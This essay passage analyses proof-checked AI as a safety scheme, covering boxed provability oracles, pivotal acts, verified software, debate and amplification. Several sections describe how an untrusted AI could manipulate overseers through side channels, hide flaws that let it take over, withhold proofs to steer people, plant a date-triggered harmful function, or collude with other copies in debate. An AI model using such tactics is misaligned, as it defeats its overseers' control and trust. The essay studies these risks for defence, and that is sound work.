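For more ambitious uses, the second half of the dilemma is harder to escape. Supporters of the scheme could try to avoid dangerous generators by using narrow ones or working up to difficult results in small steps. They could instead accept a powerful general model and rely on the checker.

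### Narrow provers

A prover trained only on mathematics might be superhuman at finding proofs but know nothing about people, viruses or computer networks, so it would have little idea how to deceive anyone. If such a prover could find the required proofs, nobody would need to build a dangerous general AI to get them.

In 2025 this looked promising. Specialised provers such as Goedel Prover V2 led the original results on Verina, the benchmark the blogger used. Bursuc and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, another specialised system, had solved over half of PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems. A year later, Lwin reported that Claude Opus 5, a general model, had solved all 672 with his framework at an average cost of $4.72. On the 100 statements from software projects, general agents also matched or beat the published scores of two specialised provers, Aleph Prover (94) and Aristotle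 (69).

This comparison is rough, because the systems had different budgets and were tested at different times. A specialised prover with the same resources might catch up, but developers have less reason to build one if a general model is already good enough. ARIA dropped its plan to pay for specialised AI partly for this reason. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple says the competition would more likely than not have ended without a winner.

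Many specialised provers also know about much more than mathematics, which matters for safety. Their developers start with a general language model and train it further on proofs, so the prover keeps much of what the original model learned. An AI trained only on mathematics would lack that broader knowledge, but might struggle to understand the code it was supposed to verify.

A narrow prover is most useful when somebody else has already found the output. For example, engineers could design a pump controller and use the prover only to find the invariant. But an AI that discovers new drugs needs some knowledge of chemistry and biology, and giving the proof to a separate narrow system doesn't make that AI less dangerous.

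Some certificates for physical systems may need only a small, specialised network. Ammann gives the example of a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system can't stay away from that state for ever. People may be unable to write such a function by hand for a complicated power grid, but they can train a network to represent one. A checker then has to confirm that the number falls at every step, which is much easier than finding the function. A narrow AI suits this task, provided somebody has supplied an accurate model of the grid.

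### Building one tool with another

A weaker generator can also reach difficult results gradually. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any later proof can use it, however many attempts failed first. The Fermat agents relied on this throughout. One step that the agents had expected to take weeks took one of them just over two hours, mainly because that agent had already proved the hard part for another purpose.

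The same idea applies to tools. Claude wrote con-leche, the Lean kernel that comes with a proof of consistency, and people can now use con-leche to check the next AI's proofs. Each tool makes the next step safer. If the AI only has to make one small improvement at a time, it may never need to be much more capable than today's models.

But Claude did that work under heavy supervision, so it isn't an example of untrusted AIs improving the tools by themselves. Better checkers and larger libraries save the generator from proving the same thing twice, which helps a great deal with long proofs, but they don't make it more inventive. It still has to come up with any idea that isn't in the library. If the next tool is meant to be a stronger AI, somebody has to prove something useful about a large neural network, which nobody currently knows how to do.

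### Using the strongest models anyway

The third option is to let powerful general models write the proofs, as they increasingly do. The argument for the scheme places no limit on the generator's intelligence, but it assumes that the generator acts only through outputs that the checker has accepted. Restricting a powerful AI to that channel during training and use is a separate safety problem, which proofs about its outputs don't solve.

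Tegmark's plan to extract verified programs from neural networks relies most heavily on a capable generator. He points out that cats can't turn any of their knowledge into programs, while people can do this with a modest part of theirs. He conjectures that this share keeps growing with intelligence, so an AI close to superintelligence could turn much of its knowledge into programs.

If he is right, the plan works best with the kind of AI that is most dangerous to train. The comparison with cats also isn't strong evidence. People can write down how to multiply two numbers, but they can't say how they recognise a friend's face, and nobody has been clever enough to write that skill as a short set of rules. A more intelligent AI might have more of both kinds of knowledge.

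Better proof tools could speed up the development of powerful AI. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their models, and his programme's tools could provide them. He sees this as good for both sides, because models would get better at proofs, which would make the tools more valuable. A kernel is also harder to cheat than a set of ordinary tests. But if practising proofs improves a model's general reasoning, the same training could make it more dangerous outside the gate.

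The Fermat run did not test the scheme's central assumption. The agents messaged one another, wrote progress reports for people, and discussed the result in the team's chat. This was reasonable because nobody was treating Claude as an enemy, but a hostile AI could have used the same channels to influence the people who ran it. Under the checked-output scheme, those people would have seen only the finished proof.

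Even that restriction is impossible to keep if the AI also helps write the specification or the world model. A draft of either has to reach people before anyone can use it to prove something, so no checker can approve it first. If these jobs need a much stronger AI than proving does, people will depend on the most dangerous systems for the parts of the scheme where proofs protect them least.

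## Whether checked outputs could be decisive

Suppose a careful company has a capable generator and a sound checker, and uses only outputs with valid proofs. A less careful company can still run an equally capable AI with no checker. The careful company's precautions protect people from the less careful one only if the checked outputs include something that limits what the less careful company, or its AI, can do.

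### The case for a pivotal act

A *pivotal act* is a single achievement large enough to end the danger from unsafe AI built by others. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a safe AI is of little help unless it makes such an act possible. If many groups can build a dangerous AI, the outcome still depends on the least careful group, even after another group builds a safe one. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act would have to be.

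Others reject this standard. Paul Christiano has argued that no single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems can reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a dangerous AI could otherwise have used to gain power. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to even intending a pivotal act. He argues that a company that plans to stop all its rivals single-handedly gives them a reason to distrust it, which makes agreement between them less likely.

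A verified encryption library is worth very little by Yudkowsky's standard, but may be well worth having by Christiano's. People can therefore agree about everything a checker does and still disagree about whether the scheme matters.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky examined a proof-checked AI in a dialogue between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, a sceptic. Bob complains from the start that restrictions make an AI less useful. An AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other AIs. One that only answers questions could do this if somebody asked it how to build such a system, but Bob thinks that would be no safer. Alice responds to his objections by tightening the restrictions:

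| Alice's restriction | How it helps | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | It has no machines to act with | Its goals may be wrong, so it may want to do more than answer |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | It can't touch anything on Earth | The currents in its circuits affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can't work out how to control those waves | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
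| It knows nothing about people and answers in a few bits | It has little room for persuasion | It can learn a lot from its own code, and send signals through its timing |
| People control the timing and ask only which of two policies is better | It can choose only between two answers | It can choose the answer that helps a future hostile AI |
| It proves theorems that people chose in advance, and a checker outputs only 0 or 1 | It can't get a false answer accepted | None on safety |

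The theorems in the last version are statements in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics, so Yudkowsky calls the system a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Nobody reads the proof, and thermite burns the checker afterwards. Bob grants that this "might actually work". An AI asked to compare two policies can give either answer, regardless of which is true. In this system, the AI can make a sound checker output 1 only if the theorem has a proof, so it can only choose whether to supply one.

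Bob then calls the system useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. She says the AI could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob replies that this would be one more contribution to a large pool, and that MIRI's own research would be only a week or a month ahead if it had always had such a machine. He says his colleagues rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is thinking up theorems, and once they have the right one, they can usually move on.

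Alice proposes that the AI also suggest theorems, such as a design for a new AI with a proof about it. Bob objects that this would be unsafe because the AI would again have many ways to influence people, and it might hide a flaw in the design that later lets it take over.

Bob claims that the hard part is thinking up theorems, and that letting the AI choose them is dangerous. The first claim depends on the field. It may be true of research on how an ideal AI should reason, but an engineer who wants a packet filter to stay within its own memory already knows what to prove. The second is more general, and a hostile AI writing its own specification poses the same danger.

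In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky made the broader claim that there is no pivotal output people can check and then safely use. He argued that a pivotal output has to achieve something people couldn't have worked out for themselves, so they can't foresee all its consequences either. If they fully understood an AI's plans in some area, the AI would be weaker than they are in that area.

This argument is incomplete because a proof can cover cases that nobody has foreseen individually. The invariant for the water tank, for example, covers infinitely many sequences of inflows. But a proof covers only what is in the world model. Proving that a plan to destroy the world's GPUs is safe would require a model of how governments and armies would react, which nobody can write. A proof about a file-compression program needs hardly any model of the world, but the program won't stop anyone from building dangerous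 AI. The outputs that would change the world the most tend to require the largest world models to verify. There may be exceptions, and one good exception would refute Yudkowsky's claim.

### Looking for an exception

Yudkowsky would welcome a decisive proof. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him from a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, finding it would become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. People might then get by with a "shallow mind", which finds proofs through an enormous memory and a deep search but lacks the general reasoning that would also help it manipulate people. He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such a mind without killing everybody.

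The aliens' offer is hypothetical, so the post proposes a plan with more steps. People would use a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more in areas such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science, then spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research. For comparison, the post puts the NSA's annual budget at $10 billion and the CIA's at $15 billion. The AI would help the agency by attacking common encryption and finding unknown security flaws. Once the agency had enough international standing, it would support a ban on dangerous research and an agreement to limit computing power.

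One reader replied that these are two plans, one for making money and one for saving the world with it. The reader argued that plenty of clever people already look for ways to make money with AI, and that a rich donor or a government could pay for the second plan now. The author agreed. Another reader expected thieves to try to steal such a valuable AI. The author would keep it offline in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but conceded that a state might still steal it.

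The plan relies on the checker only for its early steps. A proof can show that a piece of mathematics is right, but it can't persuade governments to accept a ban. The money may also go to the wrong people, such as companies that build the kind of powerful general AI the agency would be watching. Anthropic, one of those companies, floated on the Nasdaq in the same week that its employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

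Broken encryption is easy to check, because a key either decrypts a message or it doesn't. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One contains an algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the mathematical problems behind two current standards. In theory it is faster than earlier methods on a quantum computer, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical attack, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

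So this candidate hasn't proved decisive yet. The company also showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, then published the papers so that others could strengthen their standards. An intelligence agency would have wanted to keep a practical attack secret while banks and hospitals went on using the broken method.

### Getting a design out one bit at a time

Another LessWrong post, a reply to "AGI Ruin", also proposes a sealed AI with a one-bit output, but would use it for more than proving theorems. A reader objected that an output of 1 would show only that some design for, say, a nanotechnological device exists, without revealing the design. The author answered that people can recover the design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions.

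In the tank example, people ask for the highest whole-number threshold at which the pump can switch on without the tank ever overflowing. They then ask whether it is above 5, 7, 8 and 9. The answers are yes, yes, yes and no, so the threshold is 9. Each answer has a proof. The AI can prove the last one by showing that, with any higher threshold, an inflow of 0.5 followed by 1 in every step takes the level from 5 to 5.5 and eventually to 9.5 and 10.5. A threshold of 7 is also safe, but the AI can't steer people towards it, because only one answer fits the question.

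People could similarly recover a 1,000-bit design with about 1,000 questions, as long as they ask for exactly one design, such as the first in alphabetical order among the shortest that meet the specification. But the AI would also have to prove negative answers, such as that no suitable design begins with a 0, and these proofs may be enormous. The author therefore proposes replacing ordinary proofs with interactive ones, in which the checker questions the AI.

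The author gives a frank verdict on each possible request:

| Request | The author's verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems, programs, chips, security flaws or broken codes | Clearly possible, probably not pivotal | They bring money and power but don't stop other developers |
| Nanotechnology | Possibly feasible, clearly pivotal | Somebody has to describe the devices and their manufacture mathematically |
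| A more capable AI | Probably possible, not pivotal | It does nothing about anyone else's AI |
| An AI that people can understand | Possibly feasible, perhaps pivotal | Somebody has to define "understandable", and the result may still be unsafe |

The request that is clearly possible is probably not pivotal, and nobody has written the specification needed for the one that clearly is. "AGI Ruin" would lead a reader to expect this pattern, but four examples from one supporter of the idea don't prove that there are no exceptions.

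The author also points out that the AI can withhold a proof it has found, which may be a fatal weakness. Suppose people ask for a safer reactor, get no answer, and turn to designing a new AI instead. If the AI withheld the proof to bring this about, it has influenced them without giving a false answer. People could run several different AIs and see whether one fails at problems the others solve, but the AIs might all withhold the same proof. People could also fix all their questions in advance, including the follow-ups to each possible answer, but they would then need a complete plan for saving the world before they started.

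### The Riemann hypothesis

Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. Several independent checkers have accepted the 17-million-line Lean proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the formal wording of the hypothesis, according to their statement in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

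The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president says in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) that the rules date from a "pre-AI era". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but expects the path to human understanding to be arduous.

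Nobody has yet published a full account of the argument that people can read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said it filled more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary, and doesn't yet understand all of it himself.

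Alice was right that a checker can show people that an AI's theorem is true, even when none of them can follow the argument. The check matters because AI-written mathematics still contains mistakes. According to Xena, three of the papers OpenAI released in October without Lean code have already failed because of a sign error.

Bob was right that the theorem wouldn't save the world. It has been public for only two weeks, but there was never much reason to expect it to have a strategic effect. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers and books had worked out what would follow from it. Anyone with a practical use for it could already have acted as if it were true.

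The case is weaker evidence about where the hard part lies. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He says he had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him. In the extracts quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to repeat a construction in the argument √X times to deal with primes up to size X. He thinks this step will astonish other mathematicians.

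An AI can think up intermediate theorems, and people don't have to trust its choices, because Lean checks that the final theorem follows from them. But Bernhard Riemann stated that final theorem in 1859. Nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would make the world safe from careless developers, and if an AI proposed one, Bob's other objection would apply.

Claude exchanged ideas with Alpöge for weeks, and nobody tried to prevent it from influencing the people it worked with, so it was not an oracle in a sealed box either. The case also gives little support to Yudkowsky's hope for a shallow mind, since the AI that found the proof was an internal version of a general-purpose model.

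The proof alarmed Yudkowsky, who compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works. He thinks the methods will extend to any task with a definite test, including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says this is possible, but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

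Either way, progress came faster than most people expected. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the announcement forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. If he is right about the methods, the advances that produce a powerful prover also leave less time to find a decisive use for it.

### Verified software

The most practical candidate is making the world's software much harder to attack. Engineers know what they want to prove, for example that no outside message can make a program write to forbidden memory, so Bob's complaint about not knowing the theorem hardly applies. If power stations, banks and data centres run software without such flaws, a hostile AI from any developer, careful or not, has fewer ways to steal money, take over computers or copy itself.

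Several companies are working on using AI to verify programs in hours or days, where experts can take years by hand. Cade Metz of The New York Times describes one of them, &Truth, a new Palo Alto company co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett. Barrett argues that the methods behind the recent proofs in mathematics can also verify software. The start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence have similar plans, as do Anthropic and OpenAI.

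Microsoft has already applied Lean to software in real use. According to the Lean FRO, Microsoft researchers reported in July on verifying cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, the company's encryption library, using Aeneas, which Breitner also used for con-ron. That month, Amazon's automated-reasoning group announced the largest single donation the Lean FRO has ever received.

Encryption code is a favourable case for proof checking, because a published standard states exactly what the program should compute. Even then, the proof shows only that the program follows the standard. If somebody turned Anthropic's lattice algorithm into a practical attack, the attack would work even against programs proven to follow the affected standards.

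Most software has no such standard. Metz points out that software is messier than mathematics and that training an AI to verify it is considerably harder. Designers also can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use the program, so attackers may get in through behaviour that no specification covers.

Verifying only part of a system may also improve its security less than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital runs 200 programs that an attacker can reach, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker in. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 98%. If the hospital verifies 100 of the programs and the proofs rule out every such flaw in them, the chance is still about 87%. If it verifies 190, the chance falls to about 18%.

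The hospital would do better to start by verifying the software that keeps the programs apart, so that a break-in at the canteen's ordering system doesn't reach the drug pumps. This is the reasoning behind verified operating-system kernels and the firewall that Dalrymple proposed to ARIA. Such barriers let a small proof protect a large amount of unverified code, as long as the code has no way around them.

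Verified software would work against the plan for an intelligence agency, which relies on unknown security flaws to find out what AI developers are doing. If everybody's software became secure, the agency would lose that source of information, and careless developers could more easily keep their work secret.

None of this meets Yudkowsky's standard. A hostile AI can still persuade or bribe an employee, and secure software doesn't stop anyone from training the next AI. By Christiano's standard, secure software could be one of the more valuable things an untrusted AI produces, because people can use it without first working out how to trust the AI.

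### Competing with unverified software

Verified programs don't have to run more slowly than others. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran faster, because their proofs made run-time checks unnecessary.

Speed depends on when the proving happens. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes his first attempt at a safer Lean checker, which he began with Claude at the end of July. For every step, the program also had to build a justification in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he gave it up as too slow. He calls the additional checks a "certification tax". Con-leche doesn't need them because its proof covers every future run in advance. But AI-written programs can also be far too slow when the specification doesn't cover speed, as most of the AxDafny programs were.

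A clearer advantage of unverified software is that companies can change it more quickly. A company that adds a feature to verified software every week has to update the specification and repair the proofs each time, even if AI does much of the work. A rival that skips this can sell its product first. Customers may not notice the difference until an attack, so many will choose the product with more features.

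Verification will probably spread first where the code changes slowly and a flaw would do serious damage, as in encryption. Governments could widen its use by requiring proofs for equipment such as power-station controls. If a firewall's proof covers every possible message, the firewall will still hold when the AI attacking it becomes cleverer, although the AI may find a target outside the firewall.

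Verified AI systems cannot yet compete with unverified ones. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would extract ordinary programs, with proofs, from neural networks to replace the networks. Nobody has done this for anything like the version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A developer who gave up neural networks today would fall far behind one who kept them.

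## Formal proof compared with debate and amplification

Debate and amplification are two proposals for supervising AI that let developers keep using neural networks, which they are unlikely to give up. The networks are trained on human judgement, because much of what people want from AI has no mathematical definition. Other AIs help people judge answers that would otherwise be too hard for them. But people have to trust much more than a small proof-checking program.

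### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a game in which two AIs try to convince a human judge:

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss.

The AIs improve by playing against each other many times, much as other AIs have learned Go. Irving and colleagues hope that both will end up telling the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack. That hope depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

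"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the AIs expect to be decisive, not a full comparison of the two places.

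A short debate can settle a question that would take far longer to answer in full. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob challenges the 11. Alice then splits that range, and Bob challenges the half with the false count each time, until after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number. Alice may have to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 7 × 13. Thirty splits would be enough for the primes up to a billion.

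Once the AI is trained, Irving and colleagues would let it answer questions without a debate. People would then rely on what the AI had learned, whereas a proof checker examines every output.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from a question that is too hard for one person:

1. The person splits the question into easier ones.
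2. Copies of the current AI answer these.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the AI to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person takes on harder questions with copies of the improved AI.

At first the AI's answers are useless, and it learns by copying the person's answers to simple questions. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. For instance, to compare two plans for a city's public transport, the person might ask the AI separately about usefulness, cost and possible problems, and then decide how much each matters.

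The key assumption of amplification is that a person with several copies of the AI can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be as small as 10%, because training repeats it. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. But a program split up the questions in place of a person, so the tests don't show whether people can do this for real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

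### Looking for a hidden function

Suppose an AI has written a payroll program of 50,000 lines, and the company wants to know whether it contains a hidden harmful function.

A formal proof requires someone to first replace "harmful" with an exact rule, for example that the program sends data only to the company's bank. If the checker accepts a proof of this, the program obeys the rule for every input and on every date, so it can't send the employees' details to a stranger on 1 March. But it could still move a cent from each salary into one employee's account, because that only requires sending instructions to the bank.

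In a debate, Alice says the program is harmless and Bob says it isn't. Bob points to a line that compares the date with 1 March, and Alice says the line starts the new tax year. Bob answers that it also opens a network connection. They continue until the judge only has to look up what one instruction does. Nobody has to define "harmful" beforehand, so Bob can also report the missing cents. However, the judge will hear about a hidden function only if Bob finds it and chooses to mention it.

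With amplification, a person asks copies of the AI what each part of the program does and whether it could cause harm. This works well if the harmful code is all in one place. But one part might collect bank details for a report, another might save the report as a temporary file, and another might upload temporary files to help with repairs. Each copy could truthfully call its own part harmless, so someone would have to think to ask how the parts work together.

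| | Formal proof | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The checker, the specification and the world model | The judge, and that honesty is the AIs' best strategy | The way people split questions, and the AI's answers to the parts |
| Questions it accepts | Those that somebody can state mathematically | Anything the AIs can argue about | Anything people can split into easier questions |
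| Typical failure | The checker rejects a safe program | The judge believes a false argument | The AI learns from a wrong answer that nobody noticed |
| If the AIs collude | A sound checker still accepts only valid proofs | Nobody exposes the lie | The copies can give false answers that agree |

A proof checker's typical failure is also the least harmful, although a wrong specification can be as dangerous as a persuasive lie.

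Debate is the most exposed to collusion because it relies on Bob to attack Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs for honesty, but the AIs could then agree on a consistent set of lies. A zero-sum reward removes that incentive, but it may not be enough if both are copies of a hostile AI that cares more about getting the hidden function installed than about winning the debate. Irving and colleagues also mention that an AI might hack the debate software so that both sides always win.

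According to Christiano and colleagues, an advantage of amplification is that developers train all the copies purely to answer the questions they receive, which avoids the conflicting motives found in human organisations. But if people could be sure that an AI had no motives of its own, they wouldn't need to treat it as untrusted.

### Questions that a fast checker can settle

A checker that reads a finished proof can handle problems in NP, the class in which every yes answer has a short certificate. It can handle more problems if it can also ask the AI questions.

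For example, suppose a friend says two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. Nothing your friend writes down will prove it. Instead, you secretly toss a coin to choose a brand, pour a glass and ask which it is. If the brands taste the same, your friend has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. This is an *interactive proof*. The *prover*, your friend, makes a claim, and the *verifier*, you, tests it with questions the prover can't predict. (In guaranteed-safe AI, "verifier" has a broader meaning.)

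The class *PSPACE* contains the questions a program can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) recounts. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but the prover may need unlimited computing power.

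Irving and colleagues proved that debate can also solve any problem in PSPACE if both AIs play perfectly. In the board game, the AIs can play it out, and the judge only has to know the rules and see who wins.

Two provers who can't communicate can convince a verifier of even more. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares them to suspects trying to cover up a crime. The verifier can check each prover's answers against the other's. This works for every problem in *NEXP*, the class in which the certificate for a yes answer may be exponentially long. A certificate for a question of 100 symbols could have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, far too many for anyone to read.

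| Method | Class | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A checker reads a finished proof | NP | A sound checker |
| A verifier questions one AI | PSPACE | Questions the AI can't predict |
| Two AIs debate before a judge | PSPACE | Perfect play by both AIs, and a judge who applies the rules correctly |
| A verifier questions two AIs separately | NEXP | No communication between the AIs during questioning |

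No real AI has unlimited computing power or plays perfectly. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. Judges also make mistakes. Irving and colleagues note that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and may lose track of a debate of a hundred statements.

For questions stated in exact mathematical terms, debate can't settle anything that questioning one AI can't, and it requires more trust. Its advantage is that it can use human judgement. In Shamir's method, the checker translates a computation into algebra and asks the AI questions about the algebra. A person's opinion can't be translated this way, because nobody can write down how the person forms it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's result is false for computations that may consult such a "black box". The debate result still holds for these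 computations.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single AI is sometimes enough even when the result depends on human judgement. They cite a proof that this can't work for every question, since the verifier may have to confirm every human answer that the result depends on. But it works if changing a small share of those answers wouldn't change the result. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and would change only if at least 5% of them were different. If the AI misreports 5%, checking 60 at random will catch at least one false report about 95% of the time. In the general version of their method, the AI has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

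The search for a hidden function doesn't meet this condition. One harmful line among 50,000 changes the answer from "harmless" to "harmful", but checking 60 lines at random would find it only about once in 800 attempts.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They had no solution to this *obfuscated arguments problem* and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

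For example, suppose a number N is the product of two different primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice wins because her claim about it is true. If he guesses right, she splits that range into four, and he has to guess again.

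Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she only has to turn an easy question into hard ones. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could win because he could work out the right count for each half.

A proof checker avoids this problem, because Alice would have to supply a complete proof that N is prime, and none exists. However, it also rejects claims that honest people know are true but can't fully prove.

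### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 answer, also requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each AI.

They prove that an honest debater can always win this way, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater does little more work than the argument itself requires. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The theorem has two main conditions:

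- A person could, with enough time, verify the answer by checking every step.
- The AIs can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

People's judgements also differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which Alice predicts how likely people are to agree with a step. In their example, she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its method. She predicts that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with her prediction.

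The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the judgements. If every judgement becomes 1% more or less likely, the probability of the final answer changes by at most about K%. The method saves a lot of work when K is small. If one doubtful step can overturn the conclusion, K may be as large as the number of steps, and the saving disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this second theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the tool.

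Doubly-efficient debate is similar to proof checking, except that the second debater, Bob, does most of the checker's work. If a computer can check every step, Bob is unnecessary. Debate is useful when some steps need human judgement, such as whether a study's method has a serious flaw.

Writing everything out is a demanding requirement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if an argument is short in a form another AI could follow, the version people could judge may be too long for any AI to produce. For the payroll program, Alice would have to explain every line thoroughly enough to answer every reasonable objection in advance.

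### Debating with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice keep the long version to herself and give Bob an easier job:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
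4. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns rewards by correctly naming the direction of Bob's errors, and he loses whatever she gains. In the example of N, Bob can say that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so he gives each of Alice's claims a probability of 75%. To gain anything, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor, and she doesn't. If they keep splitting the range she chose, Bob's estimate of the chance that it contains the factor falls to about one in a million after ten splits.

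The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest and can answer every smaller claim correctly, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Here ρ (rho) measures how sensitive her argument is to small doubts about its parts, and d is the number of times she splits the question. The theorem also limits the reward for dishonest answers. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided she splits each question into just a few claims. His work grows about eightfold for each additional claim per split.

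Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate ρ with a drug that 40 of 60 studies find effective. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a one-in-four chance of being among them, so a 25% doubt about each study can completely overturn the conclusion. This gives a ρ of 4, which is low for an argument with so many parts.

The claim that a program contains nothing harmful is more fragile. If Alice argues that each of its four modules is harmless, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 4% doubt about the whole program. Here ρ is also 4, but the argument has only four parts, and she has to split each module again. After ten splits, her guaranteed reward is about one four-millionth, which is probably too small to train an AI with. The method takes less work than checking the full argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number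 of claims in each split.

For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any single one. This works for ordinary bugs, but a function that misbehaves only on 1 March will pass every test that uses another date. If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even when it is true, just as a sound proof checker rejects a safe program that has no proof.

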